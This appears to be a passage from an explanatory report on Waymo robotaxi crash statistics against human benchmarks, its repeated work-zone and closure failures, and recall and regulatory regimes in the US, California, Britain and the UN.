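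| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is right, the reduction would be at least 85 per cent, even allowing for chance in such a small number of crashes.

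Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For comparison with human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage from the counties where its cars drive, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the method to the first 56.7 million rider-only miles.

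The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with 1,692 crash reports from several companies and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents that weren't really crashes. They read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small (IIHS,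 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Both studies find a lower injury crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but their human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure allows for unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts its cars serve, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland. The choice of benchmark greatly affects how large Waymo's advantage appears. Still, Waymo's rate across all its cities, 0.67, is less than half the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers overall.

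One objection is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample (31 of 64) were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. Neither study can establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo also considers its mileage too small to compare deaths alone.

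Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who analysed the Cruise collision, would compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. That standard is better for judging a single decision, but it is hard to turn into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

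Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies don't publish their mileage, so researchers can count their crashes but can't calculate crash rates to compare.

### Few crashes and repeated closure failures

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways. The freeway closures are therefore outside it altogether.

Including Waymo's entries into closed lanes or work zones would hardly change the result. Waymo reported 24 of them in the spring and autumn of 2026, none of which led to a reported injury. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, against about 1,024 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82 per cent. If all 24 entries had injured somebody, the total would rise to 207 and the reduction would fall to 80 per cent.

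Waymo also averages its results across all software versions and hundreds of millions of miles, so a fault in new software would be slow to show up. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate for 10 million miles, it would cause about 7 extra crashes but change the overall reduction by less than one percentage point.

The crash rate helps a city decide whether it would rather have these cars than more human drivers. But it can't show whether the company has a known hazard under control, which workers at a road closure need to know. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident. He goes too far in rejecting the net statistical approach, because preventing hundreds of injuries matters whatever happens at closures. Still, good results elsewhere don't justify accepting a fault that the company can find and repair.

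### When a remedy fails

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the first work-zone recall, Koopman counts three problems that Waymo had tried to fix quickly: floods, school buses and work zones. Each time, the company kept operating after a first fix and more incidents followed. He doubts that any company can track all road hazards in real time and steer its cars around them. He also asks why Waymo didn't treat the quick fixes as recalls from the start. Each recall followed prominent news stories, though he accepts that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recall.

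The June update changed the software itself, but closure failures still came back in the autumn. There are at least three possible reasons, and each points to a different weakness in validation:

- The update may not have worked reliably on the kinds of closure that Waymo already knew about. More tests on variations of the spring entries could have revealed that.
- It may have worked on those and failed on new kinds, such as the traffic break. Then the list of scenarios was too narrow.
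- It may have lowered the error rate, but not by enough. Then the tests may have included too few closures to measure the rate.

Replaying the 13 spring entries would be a necessary but weak test of the update, because engineers could see those scenes while they worked on it. A fairer test withholds some closures from the engineers until the software is finished, and includes others invented by a separate team. To check the third explanation, regulators would also need to know how many closures the cars encountered.

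### Proof for an earthquake

After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to give regulators "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe. Both would require additional permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size.

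The demand is reasonable because an earthquake combines failures that engineers usually test one at a time. Traffic lights go dark, debris blocks roads, mobile networks fail, and ambulances need the same streets. A car that can handle each problem separately may still get stuck if its detour requires a map update that it can't download because the network is down.

A company can't gather data from 30,000 earthquakes, so it would have to rely on simulation and drills for proof. It could simulate its whole fleet with half the traffic lights out and a tenth of the roads blocked, and measure how many cars end up in the way of emergency vehicles. It could then cut the connection to a group of real cars on a closed course, and send its remote assistants questions at ten times the normal rate for an hour. These tests can't give a failure rate for real earthquakes, but they could have exposed the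 growing queue of questions that left cars waiting at junctions in December 2025.

### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out what a company must do before and after it starts a commercial service.

A company must test its cars for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads across the whole operational design domain. It must complete that mileage at each testing phase, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without, some of which may come from other states. Completing the mileage can't establish that a system is good, though it can screen out a bad one. By the rule of three, 50,000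 miles without a crash shows only that a car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a police-reported crash about once in 246,000 miles.

The company must therefore submit a description of its safety case that covers 14 elements, including the delay in the link to remote assistants, testing for "unknown unsafe scenarios", and exercises to test plans for incidents. None of the 14 is specific to a blackout or an earthquake, so the DMV can ask for Koopman's proof as part of the safety case but doesn't have to. To add a type of road or an area, a company must update the case and normally has to drive another 25,000 test miles.

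Since 1 July 2026, officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The provision on these notices sets no fine. The notices are mainly useful as evidence, because the DMV can respond by demanding video and sensor data.

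The company must provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, and staff who know the car's situation must answer it within 30 seconds. The same limit applies to a voice link at the car. The company must also have staff who can immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

Under AB 1777, a state law that these rules put into practice, officials can send a message that closes an area to driverless cars in an emergency. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. For a car's planner, the closure is a hard constraint added during the trip. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may still be in the area long afterwards.

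The rules also cover detours. When a driverless lorry meets a closure, its remote assistant or remote driver must follow the directions of emergency workers or traffic controllers. If the detour may be too low or too narrow, the lorry must park legally until someone has checked. It may use an alternate route only when safety requires it to keep moving, and never for commercial reasons. A shortest-path planner would not apply that last condition unless somebody added it.

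Self-driving cars must obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or on the road. This exception could allow a car to enter an empty coned-off lane to avoid a crash. It also leaves the company to decide, when it programs the car, how large an improvement in safety justifies breaking a rule.

Companies must report "immobilizations" every quarter, but the term covers only cars that stop in a live lane and that someone has to retrieve or drive away. The definition excludes most of Waymo's stops during the blackout, and any car that blocks an ambulance for 15 minutes while it waits for an answer and then drives on.

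The DMV can respond to a problem by limiting the roads, hours or weather in which a company's cars may drive, or the size of its fleet. It can do so at once if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It used this power when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem and satisfy the DMV. The rules don't require the cars to handle a set number of closures without error first.

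### When a driving decision is a defect

The federal government doesn't approve driving software before a company uses it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but none of these standards covers how a vehicle should respond to a closed lane. In its recall reports on work zones, Waymo left blank the space for the standard that a vehicle breaches.

Under U.S. recall law, the federal vehicle-safety statute of 1966 requires manufacturers to remedy safety defects, including defects in performance. A defect is covered if the vehicle's design, construction or performance creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. A brake hose that bursts on a hot day meets that test, and so can software that chooses to enter a work zone when another hazard is nearby. A federal appeals court ruled in 1975 that a defect generally means a significant number of failures in normal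 operation, with no fixed threshold.

A recall also requires the manufacturer to notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. This is partly a formality for robotaxis. According to NHTSA's work-zone report, Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it has no other owners to notify.

The idea of a remedy is a more serious mismatch. A mechanic can check that a new hose is in place, but installing an update doesn't prove the car will choose well at the next closure. NHTSA doesn't have to approve the remedy in advance. If failures continue, it can investigate whether the remedy was adequate, as it did with the school buses, but by then the cars have been back on the road for months.

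In California, a company must also send its defect report to the DMV on the day it files the report with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend the vehicles covered by an open recall. This power protects the public until the remedy is finished, but it may also make companies slower to call a problem a defect, which is a reason for the DMV to use it selectively.

### Britain and the United Nations

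Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, more of the checking happens before deployment. The government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and must write safety principles that aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is close to the standard Koopman favours, and stricter than one based on the average driver.

Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel without anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its trips and deal with problems. Regulators can demand changes, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The government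 planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before that.

The United Nations writes technical rules that many countries, though not the United States, use when they approve new vehicles. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Amendments later allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes. A person must stay in the driver's seat, so the regulation doesn't fit driverless taxis. If that person doesn't respond when the system asks them to take over, the car has to bring itself to a stop.

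A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before about January 2027. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring once vehicles are in service. It resembles California's approach, but an approval authority would examine the evidence for a type of vehicle rather than for one company's local service.

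### Who answers for a bad choice

Suppose a driverless taxi enters a closed lane because a remote assistant wrongly told it that the lane was open.

| Role | California | Britain, once the Act is fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Receives the notice, may lose its permit, and must recall a defect | Answers for how the car drives, if it is the authorised entity |
| Operator | Often the same company as the maker | Answers for overseeing the trip, under its own licence |
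| Remote assistant | The DMV can hold the mistake against the company | The operator answers to the regulator for the assistant's work |
| Passenger | Has no role in driving | Has no role in driving |

In Britain, someone in the driver's seat of a private car is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request. The UN regulation sets requirements for the manufacturer and lets each country decide on fines, criminal liability and compensation.

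An injured road worker has a separate claim for compensation. In the United States, the worker can sue the company for negligence or for a defective product, and an employer usually pays for mistakes its staff make at work. In Britain, the car's insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the worker doesn't have to work out whether the map, the software or the assistant caused the entry.

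### Should the company count as the driver?

One argument for treating the company as the driver is that it chooses the cost function, the threshold for asking an assistant for help and the number of assistants. A passenger can't change any of these, and an assistant sees one question for a few seconds. A single penalty can also lead the company to correct thousands of cars at once, whereas a fine for a human driver changes at most one person's behaviour.

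Counting the company as the driver would also make claims simpler. To prove that software is a defective product, a victim may need experts to examine millions of lines of code or the workings of a neural network. Under this rule, the victim would only have to show that a careful driver would not have entered the lane.

One objection to treating the company as the driver is that traffic penalties are suited to people. A company can't go to prison, and a fine that hurts a commuter is trivial for a large firm. Individual managers might also avoid responsibility for keeping cars running after repeated warnings. These are good reasons to use other penalties, such as permit restrictions and personal liability for hiding evidence, but not to treat the passenger or the assistant as the driver instead.

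A harder objection is that other parties may share the fault. A road authority may have failed to publish a closure, or a private owner may have damaged a sensor. The company can recover money from them afterwards, but it will charge more to cover the risk, and small companies may be unable to afford it. With privately owned cars, dividing responsibility between maker and owner needs particular care. California requires the manufacturer to prevent a car from driving itself on public roads until it has the available updates, which makes it harder to blame the owner for old software.

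Strict responsibility could also make the cars too cautious. If the company pays for every wrong entry and nothing for a blocked street, it has a reason to make its cars stop whenever the right move is unclear, even when that delays an ambulance. The company should be held responsible for both kinds of mistake. California's emergency rules begin to do this, but the state's definition of an immobilization still leaves out most of the delays.
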